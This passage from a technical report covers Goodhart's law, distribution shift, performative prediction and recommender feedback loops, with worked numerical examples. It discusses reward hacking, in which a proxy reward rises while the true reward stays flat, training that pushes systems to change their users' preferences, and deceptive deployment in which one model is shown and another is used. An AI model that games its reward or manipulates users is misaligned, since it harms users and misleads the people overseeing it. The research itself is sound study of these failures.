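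Majka and El-Mhamdi then construct a heavy-tailed case in which the options with the lowest goal values tend to have the largest discrepancies. Strong optimisation here drives the goal to its minimum of zero, rather than just returning it to its average. For a high cut-off m, the average goal among the selected options is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η sets the scale of the discrepancy and b is now the steepness of its tail, so a larger b means a lighter tail. If η is 1 and the cut-off is 10, the average is about 1/100 when b is 3 and 1/10,000 when b is 5. Unlike in the independent case, the lighter tail does more damage. This is a single example designed for the purpose, but it proves that the weight of the tail does not by itself determine the effect of strong optimisation when goal and discrepancy are related.

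Light tails don't guarantee a benign result either. Kwa and colleagues consider true values that are standard normal and a proxy that is exact for values outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the proxy has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. At very high cut-offs, nearly every option that passes has a true value inside the range and a large positive error, so the average true value of the selected options stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The limit should be 1, because among the options inside the range, those closest to 1 need the smallest error to pass. In either case the average is bounded, which it would not be if the noise were independent of the true value.

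Researchers define "strong" Goodhart in different ways. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it for a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top options, while Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only for cases where the goal goes to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law example with independent noise is therefore strong by the first definition but not by the second.

### What the static results leave open about drift

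All of these theorems describe a fixed joint distribution of goal and proxy. They can apply to a stale model if G stands for present value, but only for one date at a time. They don't show how the discrepancy grows as a population changes, whether its tail becomes heavier, or how long a model can go without refitting before strong selection does harm. The discrepancies may be close to normal if tastes change through many small, independent influences, but their tail could be much heavier if most videos keep their value while a few lose nearly all of it, for instance after a scandal. Only data on the particular population can show how heavy the tail is.

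It is also unclear how relevant the limits are to bounded measures. A predicted chance of finishing a video can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, so neither the prediction nor its error has a heavy tail in the strict sense. A theorem about infinitely high cut-offs may not predict how the few highest-scoring videos perform, which is what matters to the service.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot find the point where optimisation becomes harmful in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody knows the tail of the discrepancy between it and the proxy. They conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a fixed limit on optimisation. They also use a static framework, and set aside the effect of a model on its own data because they consider research on it too preliminary. Their argument seems too pessimistic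 for moderate selection, where a service can ask viewers how much they value a sample of its recommendations. It is more convincing for extreme selection, because a random sample of 10,000 videos would contain about one from the top 0.01%, which is too few to learn much about the rest of that group.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closest to modelling people who change. They simulate a user whose current preference is a weighted average of a fixed preference and everything the user has already seen. The measure used to choose a recommendation algorithm puts ten times too much weight on the fixed preference. After 100 recommendations, the fixed preference makes up less than 5% of what the user wants, but the measure still treats it as a third. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099,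 scored only 986 on the goal, where the best candidate scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive but not compelling evidence. They also say their theorems do not apply to deployed algorithms of this kind, because the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is probably not independent of the goal.

### Varying the optimisation pressure

To tell ageing from a Goodhart failure, one can hold the population fixed, vary the optimisation pressure and see whether the gap changes. If ageing alone had lowered every video's value by 0.5, the gap would be 0.5 both across the whole catalogue and among the top 1%. In the first constructed example, the gap grows from zero across the whole catalogue to 0.533 among the top 1%.

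We can compare the three populations from the earlier talent-show example by the gap, which is the predicted share of videos finished minus the actual share, with and without selection. Without selection, the service shows each viewer the talent show or the documentary at random, and with selection it follows last year's rule.

| Population | Finished, random choice | Finished, last year's rule | Gap, random choice | Gap, last year's rule |
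|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older viewers join | 41% | 56% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Tastes cross over | 50% | 40% | 0 points | 25 points |
| The show fades with everyone | 42.5% | 55% | 7.5 points | 10 points |

When tastes cross over, the overall prediction for randomly chosen videos is exactly right, so the whole gap comes from selection. Last year's rule also does worse than random choice, which makes this a harmful Goodhart failure even if the service had no part in changing anyone's tastes. When the show fades, three quarters of the gap would exist without any selection, so that failure is mostly ageing.

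In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a proxy reward in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They used 27 levels of optimisation pressure and measured the true reward, whose definition stayed the same throughout. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as pressure increased. This shows that a reversal is fairly common without any drift, but the figure is not an estimate for systems in use, because they generated the tasks and rewards at random. They also point out that optimising against a learned reward is itself a distribution shift, because the agent moves towards cases that the reward model may not have learned to judge.

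A gap can also grow with optimisation when the true reward never improves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with a proxy reward that favoured surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero.

Even on its first day, a noisy proxy has a gap that grows with pressure, so such a gap is not evidence of drift. The service also needs the same comparison for the period when it fitted the model. In the first constructed example, the gap was zero at every cut-off last year, so drift accounts for all of this year's gap. If the gap had grown just as steeply with pressure last year, refitting the same kind of model to newer data would probably not help much.

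The comparison also requires a measure of the target that does not come from the proxy, such as a viewer survey. Sorting existing videos by score can reveal only regressional and extremal effects. Causal and adversarial effects depend on how viewers and video makers respond to the recommendations, so to detect them the service would have to make recommendations at different levels of optimisation pressure and wait for people to respond.

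## Models that change the population they predict

So far, this report has treated changes in the population as independent of the model a system uses. But a video service that puts a video at the top of the page gets more people to watch it, so its next batch of data depends partly on its own predictions. For almost a century, economists have discussed forecasts that alter what they forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the idea the form that most machine-learning researchers now use. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of light traffic can instead make itself wrong by drawing enough drivers to the road.

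Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, count some of these effects as cases of Goodhart's law. For example, if the number of books in a home helps to predict a student's success, families may buy books to improve a child's chance of admission. They consider performativity broader than Goodhart's law because drivers who crowd onto a recommended road aren't manipulating anything. The lack of manipulation distinguishes the traffic example from adversarial Goodhart, but not from causal Goodhart, which doesn't require anyone to game the measure.

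### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the joint distribution of features and outcomes once a system uses that model. The function D is called the distribution map. The loss that matters after deployment is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[ loss(f_θ(X), Y) ]

In the earlier formula for R0, the distribution stayed fixed when a developer changed the model. Here θ appears twice because changing the model also changes the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

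Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell as a story about loans. There are two groups of applicants, with X = 1 and X = −1. The bank predicts that a share 1/2 + θX of each group will repay, but the share that does repay is

1/2 + (a + bθ)X

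where a is the difference that exists without the model and b is the strength of the feedback. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = a/(1 − b) and the optimal one has θ = a/(1 − 2b). The table uses a = 0.2 and b = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment in the two groups | Actual repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 0.250 |
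| Fitted to the resulting data | 0.2 | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model predicts both groups' repayment rates exactly. The optimal model is off by ten percentage points for each group, yet has a lower prediction error because its extreme predictions push applicants towards outcomes that are easier to predict. This harms the weaker group, since only 20% of its members repay, whereas 30% would have if the bank had treated everyone alike. The model is optimal only in that it minimises prediction error, which is a poor proxy for the good of the applicants.

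Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that an institution can lower its loss further by showing people one model and deciding with another. If the bank in this example published predictions of 100% and 0%, actual repayment would move to 82.5% and 17.5%. The bank would cut its error to 0.144 by privately using 82.5% and 17.5% as its predictions.

### The classic condition for convergence

Most developers deal with a shift by retraining on recent data, whatever caused the shift. In the theory, this becomes repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous one produced:

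θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E_D(θ(t))[ loss(f_θ(X), Y) ]

In the loan example, the next θ is 0.2 + 0.25θ, so every round of retraining closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for this kind of convergence, which depends on three numbers:

- ε is the population's sensitivity. If two models' parameters are a distance s apart, the distributions they produce are at most εs apart, measured by the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
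- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the result compactly. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from the data of model θ, then

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

If εβ/γ is 0.5, for example, two models that differ by 1 lead to retrained models that differ by at most 0.5. Whenever the ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Curvature limits how far the best model moves when the data change. If the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a slight change in the population can make a very different model the best fit.

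The condition is easier to meet if the model affects only part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) multiplies the ratio by 1 − α, where α is the weight of the part that doesn't depend on the model. With an α of 0.5, retraining still works at up to twice the sensitivity.

Retraining can converge to a model with a high loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the population's sensitivity, ε, is small enough and the loss is sufficiently well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all models. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining is certain to converge in that range, so it would lead a developer to this model.

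### Decisions with a threshold

The sensitivity condition rules out many ordinary decision rules. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, raising a patient's prediction from 19.9% to 20.1% changes that patient's treatment and perhaps the outcome. The distribution map then has a jump, so no finite ε satisfies the condition.

There may be no stable model in such cases. Suppose a navigation app predicts the travel time on two routes, and nearly all drivers take the one it predicts to be faster. Whichever route is crowded takes 40 minutes, and the other takes 20. If the app predicts 20 minutes for the first route and 40 for the second, drivers crowd onto the first, which then takes 40 minutes while the second takes 20. Retraining on those times swaps the predictions, drivers switch routes, and the new model is as wrong as the old one, so repeated retraining never settles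 on a model.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gets around this by letting the developer choose at random between several models. The mixture counts as stable if no single model would do better on the data pooled from all of them. The app could alternate at random between two models that both predict about 30 minutes for each route, with one leading drivers to take the first route and the other the second. Each route then takes 30 minutes on average, and no fixed prediction would do better. A mixture can be stable in this sense without being very accurate, since the predictions for both routes are wrong by ten minutes every day.

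A stable mixture always exists, but finding one by the earlier method could take a great many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, their algorithm needs roughly d log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted distance from stability, so each tenfold increase in precision adds a fixed number of deployments. For a model with millions of parameters, this is still far more than any service could make. Farina and Perdomo also show that when the classic ratio is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture produces a single stable model. When the ratio is well above 1, finding a single stable model can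 be computationally intractable, according to other work they cite.

### A stable signal plus feedback

The classic convergence condition requires the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, instead allows strong influence but assumes a particular form for it. If the service uses predictions h, the mean outcome is

E[Y | X] = a f*(X) + b h(X)

Here f* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and b is the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's example, Y is the time a visitor spends watching a video and f* might be the video's quality. Predictions affect watch time because the platform displays videos more prominently when their predicted watch time is high.

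Retraining with squared error sets each new prediction equal to the mean outcome under the last one, so that

f(t+1) = a f* + b f(t)

The table follows this process from predictions of zero, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. All values are multiples of f*.

| Times retrained | Prediction in use | Mean outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.438 | 0.098 |
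| 3 | 0.438 | 0.507 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.653 | 0.006 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

The limit is a/(1 − b), the same formula as for the stable model in the loan example. To the service's developers, this would look like drift that gradually settles down. Each model predicts too little watch time, but each retraining reduces the error until there is none on fresh data. Without the feedback, the mean outcome would have been 0.2 f*, so more than two thirds of the watch time that the final model correctly predicts comes from the model's own influence.

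Hardt's interpretation is more favourable. The final model's predictions are all the same multiple of f*, so it ranks videos by the stable signal even if the first model ranked them badly. If 90% of a click reflects where the platform displays an item and 10% reflects the item's quality, repeated retraining still leads to a ranking by quality. But with b = 0.9, the error inherited from the first model shrinks by only a tenth each round, so it takes 44 rounds to fall below 1% of its original size. A service that retrains monthly would need more than three and a half years, and its viewers' tastes would probably change for other reasons in that time.

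If b is above 1, predictions run away. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.5, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625, and the numbers keep growing. Hardt shows that regularisation can prevent this. Developers normally use regularisation, a penalty on complicated or extreme models, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here a penalty of δ times the squared prediction divides each update by 1 + δ:

f(t+1) = (a f* + b f(t)) / (1 + δ)

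This converges whenever b, ignoring its sign, is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the example settles at 0.4 f*.

The penalty restores the ranking but not the accuracy. When the prediction is 0.4, the mean outcome is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so actual watch time is always twice what the model predicts. Without the penalty, there is an accurate stable model at 0.2/(1 − 1.5) = −0.4, but it would be worse because its negative sign ranks the videos in reverse order of quality. A service that needs only a ranking can also rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of f* for any positive b, from almost any starting point.

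### Measuring feedback from two rounds of retraining

Hardt also derives a way to estimate b from three successive models. Without a penalty,

b = (f(t+2) − f(t+1)) / (f(t+1) − f(t))

In the first example, the changes are 0.2 and 0.14, so b is 0.14/0.2 = 0.7. The signal is then f(t+1) − b f(t), or 0.2 f*, and dividing it by 1 − b gives the stable point without any further retraining. The calculation also gives the watch time there would be without the feedback, which is more useful to a service that cares about quality.

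But the estimate works only if nothing else changes. Suppose the signal strengthens from 0.2 to 0.25 before the second retraining, perhaps because of a holiday. The models would then be 0, 0.2 and 0.39, and the formula gives b = 0.95. The developer would calculate a stable point of 0.2/0.05 = 4, when the true one is 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83.

Outside drift can produce exactly the same sequence of models as feedback. If b is zero and the signal rises from 0.2 to 0.34, three successive models are again 0, 0.2 and 0.34. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the population responded to the model or changed on its own. Hardt notes that when signal and feedback vary over time, ratios of successive changes identify b only if one restricts how they vary. To separate the two causes, a service needs other evidence, such as an experiment that changes what some people see.

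### A wrong ranking that survives retraining

Hardt's ranking result depends on b being the same for every item. People might look for one video by name but watch another only when it starts automatically, so prominence will affect the second much more. If item x has signal s(x) and feedback b(x), its prediction settles at

s(x) / (1 − b(x))

Suppose video A has a signal of 0.3 and feedback of 0.2, and video B has a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.7.

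| Times retrained | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Video ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | A |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.340 | A |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.438 | B |
| Limit | 0.375 | 0.667 | B |

The first model ranks the videos correctly, but retraining makes the ranking wrong, and more frequent retraining would only produce the mistake sooner. A test on current data can't reveal the mistake, because people do watch B for longer once the service promotes it. This is a causal Goodhart failure if the service should be maximising the stable signal. The service ranks videos by a proxy that its own ranking has raised, most of all for the video that depends most on promotion.

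A penalty can help here too. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 0.167 for A and 0.154 for B, which is the right order, and in this example any δ above 0.7 would also produce that order. But the developers couldn't know that threshold without already knowing how feedback differs between the videos. Hardt shows that the two-step estimate works for each item separately, though it is still vulnerable to outside drift.

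The stable signal is only the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence, so it may not be the target either. For example, a misleading thumbnail attracts viewers wherever it appears, which raises the signal without making the video more valuable. Repeated recommendations might also change what viewers want, which is a separate problem from their effect on what viewers watch today.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

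A prediction model can harm people from its first day in use and still pass later tests of accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the therapy has serious side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who don't.

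Suppose each group contains half of the patients. In the slow-growing group, 60% survive for six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. The new policy lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUC, the measure of ranking described earlier, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because the model already predicted worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and withholding their treatment widens the gap in survival between the groups.

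Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a yes-or-no feature, a past policy that treated everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. If treatment never lowers the probability of the outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, regardless of how good the model was at the start. In their numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

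A model's AUC can fall because doctors used the model to help patients. Suppose half of patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack, the other half have a 10% risk, and none are getting a certain drug. Doctors then use a model to give the drug to the high-risk half, whose risk falls to 15%. Heart attacks drop from 20% of patients to 12.5%, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would cause more heart attacks. The table gives the interpretation for each situation in van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting, excluding cases in which outcomes don't change.

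| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

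Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment has not changed or it makes no difference, so a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, and only 20% do, so a calibration check would reveal a problem. But the heart-attack model also loses its calibration, because it predicts a 30% risk for patients who now have a 15% risk. To tell harm from benefit, a hospital has to check whether outcomes improved or worsened, and it needs some assurance that the new policy caused the change.

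These theorems cover only a simple case. Many hospitals already vary treatment from patient to patient, and most models use many features. The paper leaves both complications to future work, so the table is not a general guide to changes in AUC. The example still disproves the general claim that good accuracy after deployment shows a model is safe.

### Existing users and the wider population

Developers often test a model on some users before releasing it to everyone. The results can mislead them if those users respond to predictions differently from the rest. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how far one can generalise from such a sample when both the sample and the population react to the predictions.

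In the worst case Rodemann and colleagues identify, a model's predictions come true in the sample but fail in the wider population because people there respond to them differently. In their example, a navigation company tests a model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The drivers in the test trust the app and behave in ways that make its forecasts come true. The company retrains the model on their behaviour and becomes more confident in it. Drivers in the wider area then do the opposite of what the app predicts. Rodemann and colleagues call the first stage an "empirical echo chamber". They do not claim that users usually split in this way, only that a guarantee must allow for this case if it makes no assumption about how people respond.

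Their guarantees limit how much worse a model can perform on the population than on the sample. The limits become looser as the share of people in the sample whose data changed after deployment grows. An organisation that wants its predictions to make a difference therefore faces a trade-off. For example, an employment agency that uses a model to assign training may help more people by assigning more places, but it then learns less about how the model would perform on people it hasn't yet served.

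Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the theory with German labour-market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature two weeks later. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than about 0.3. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this, and the response of that 3% for the other 0.29. The guarantee is loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of 0.69. The records contained no predictions, so some of the 1,816 may have changed for reasons unrelated to any model.

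One of their results seems to contradict the case for retraining. The initial model has a tighter guarantee than any successor retrained on the same sample of people reacting to the model. They therefore recommend keeping the initial model and using the later data to estimate how strongly the population will respond. Perdomo and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the developer retrains on data from the whole population that the model affects. When the only new data come from test users, each round of retraining fits those users' reactions more closely and may fit everyone else's less well. A retrained model could still have lower error in practice, though, despite its looser guarantee.

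### What retraining can fix

Retraining replaces an outdated description of a population with a current one, after both outside drift and induced shift. When feedback is weak, it needs only a few rounds to catch up with its own effects. A bank whose predicted default rates are too low can correct them by retraining, without knowing why. In Hardt's model, retraining continues to work while the signal changes. If the feedback stays below the limit, the first model's influence fades, and the predictions converge if the population eventually settles.

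In the radiotherapy example, retraining would remove the one warning sign. A model refitted to the new data predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is now correct. The centre continues to treat only the other group, so the next batch of data looks the same. The refitted model is stable and calibrated, and its AUC is 0.71, up from the original model's 0.60 before deployment. Yet only 40% of patients survive for six months, compared with 50% under the old policy. Because patients with fast-growing tumours are never treated under this policy, collecting more data from it would not show how they respond to treatment.

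Missing outcomes cause similar trouble for lenders, who learn whether people repay only if they grant the loan. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining on accepted applicants alone can lead as far from the right model as the range of parameters allows, even if applicants don't react to the model. In their example, 90% of applicants have x = −1, 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model gives each applicant a score of θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. With complete data, the best θ is 0 and everyone gets a loan. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, and the lender becomes more confident that the other 90% will default. Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining with a worst-case estimate for each missing outcome, which keeps the model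 within a bounded distance of the stable one. In their lending experiments, this method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known.

Developers can also try to minimise the performative risk directly. Ordinary retraining can't do this, as Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain, because it uses data collected under the current model, which contain no information about how the population would respond to a different one. Methods for finding the optimal model must estimate that response, usually by assuming a form for the distribution map or by deploying many different models. They are worth the effort only if the loss measures what the system is supposed to achieve. In the loan example, the optimal model would give the weaker group overly pessimistic predictions and so cause fewer of its members to repay.

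Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that developers of medical models estimate how each treatment would affect a patient instead of predicting outcomes under the treatment that was customary. To test whether a model helps, they favour a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

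## Changed preferences and short-term metrics in recommender systems

A recommender system shapes its own training data. The video service scores its catalogue for a viewer and shows the twenty highest-scoring videos. The viewer picks one or leaves, and the service logs the choice and uses it at the next refit to help train the model that selects the next twenty. In Hardt's model of this feedback, promotion raises watch time without changing what people want. But people may also change from one visit to the next. After watching ten true-crime videos, one viewer may develop a taste for them, which is concept drift. Another may find them dull and cancel, which contributes to covariate shift by changing who stays.

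Either change can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the model predicts choices correctly 90% of the time for half of the viewers and 50% of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If everyone in the second half leaves, accuracy rises to 90%, although the model is the same and the service has lost half its viewers.

### Hidden incentives to change users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training encourages a system to improve its results by changing its users. They call induced shift "auto-induced". They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if training still does not lead the system towards it. Ordinary training of a click predictor hides the incentive to change users, because each update reduces error on current data and does not account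 for how today's predictions affect tomorrow's data.

In their simplest test, a model guesses two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the model guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the first number's error of 1, for a total of about 1.25.

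Ordinary training almost never led to this trick, but population-based training often did when the population was large. Population-based training trains many copies of a model in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that has made its own task easier scores well at the next comparison, so its parameters spread.

Restricting a system to immediate rewards does not always hide the incentive either. In a second test, one action loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An algorithm that counts only immediate reward should avoid this action, but Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, chose it 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The algorithm tends to repeat its actions, so its estimates credited the current action with a point that came from the previous one.

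Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, the model chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top always increases the user's interest in it. Users of each type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article. Over 20 runs, population-based training reached higher accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

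At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each model between parallel copies of the environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the two simple tests but not on the news site.

The simulation shows that a developer can keep the same performance measure, change only the training method, and end up with a system that changes its users more. The results required a roughly even mix of users at the start and a mix that changed faster than individual interests. The simulation cannot show how much real recommendations change people's tastes, because the researchers programmed every recommendation to have an effect.

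### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

Before releasing a new recommender, a service would ideally know how it will affect users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate this from old logs. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u(t) and an item as a list x(t). The dot product u(t)·x(t) is the item's value to that person. Logs don't record preferences, so the researchers assume that the higher an item's value to a person, the more likely that person is to pick it.

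The researchers train a neural network on past recommendations and choices. The network estimates a person's next preferences from their history, and the choice rule turns these into a prediction of the next choice, which the researchers can check against the log. To test a new recommender, they let it make a recommendation, simulate the person's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

They also need a standard for judging the predicted changes. Instead of trying to define a bad change, they list a few "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to be harmful, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

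D = Σ E[ u(t)·x(t) − u_safe(t)·x(t) ], summed over t

Here x(t) is the item the person chooses under the new recommender, u(t) is the preferences they have by then, and u_safe(t) is the preferences they would have under the safe shift. If a viewer now values the chosen video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 under the safe shift, that step adds 0.7 to the total. One choice of safe shift is no change from the initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if people saw random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

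To penalise other changes, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders to choose items that score well by current preferences and by both safe standards, all weighted equally. The table shows the results for simulated users. A short-horizon recommender maximises the score of the next choice, and a long-horizon one maximises the total score over time.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
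|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but only because it had changed its users' preferences. What they chose had about zero value by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30%. The penalised recommender's high scores in the last two columns are partly circular, since it was trained to maximise them. They show that a developer can limit these shifts, but not that doing so makes users better off.

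These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real service could observe. The network overestimated the scores of the recommenders that changed users most. For the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, the three scores add up to about 6.3, but the network estimated 8.9. The network is a population model fitted to behaviour under old recommenders, so recommenders that change people a lot take it furthest from its training data. The network still ranked the penalised recommenders well above the others.

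Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, in a setting they designed so that a long-horizon recommender would gain from shifting users' preferences. Random recommendations aren't neutral, because random picks from a catalogue that is mostly sport will be mostly sport. The penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome, such as discovering a love of opera.

### The diversity paradox

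More recent simulations start from records of real behaviour. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase histories and found that recommendations made each person's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. Both effects can occur together because, if everyone adds the same bestseller to their basket, each basket becomes more varied but also more like the others.

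In February 2026, the same team, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, re-examined the paradox in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They added listening records from the music site Last.fm and simulated eight recommendation algorithms, which they retrained monthly for two years. For each choice, simulated users followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all their consumption goes to one of many items.

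At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon this effect was small, but total demand was much more concentrated at higher adoption rates. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Over time, however, individual consumption became less even at every adoption rate. The study concludes that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

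That conclusion seems too strong. Consumption also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, where simulated users never followed a recommendation, so something other than recommendations must have caused at least that part of the trend. One candidate is the rule for independent choices, which takes 40% of the options from the items the person has already consumed most. The effect of recommendations is the difference in consumption between adoption rates at the same date. By that comparison, recommendations made individual listening on Last.fm more even, though consumption was narrowing for everyone.

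The Gini coefficient also measures how evenly someone's purchases are spread across the products they buy, not how many different products they buy. Someone who buys two products five times each has a coefficient of 0. Someone who buys nine products once and a tenth product eleven times has a coefficient of 0.45, despite buying five times as many different products. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute SpectralCF's apparent diversification on Last.fm to people redistributing their attention among music they already listened to.

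Experiments with real users have not settled whether recommendations broaden or narrow individual choices. In their review of earlier work, Barlacchi and colleagues cite experiments that found each effect, including one on Spotify that found narrowing. These experiments all measure what people consume, which can change even if their preferences don't.

### Whose preferences count after a change

If a service has changed what its viewers want, their reported satisfaction may not show whether it has served them well, because they might judge it differently if it had treated them differently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem mathematically.

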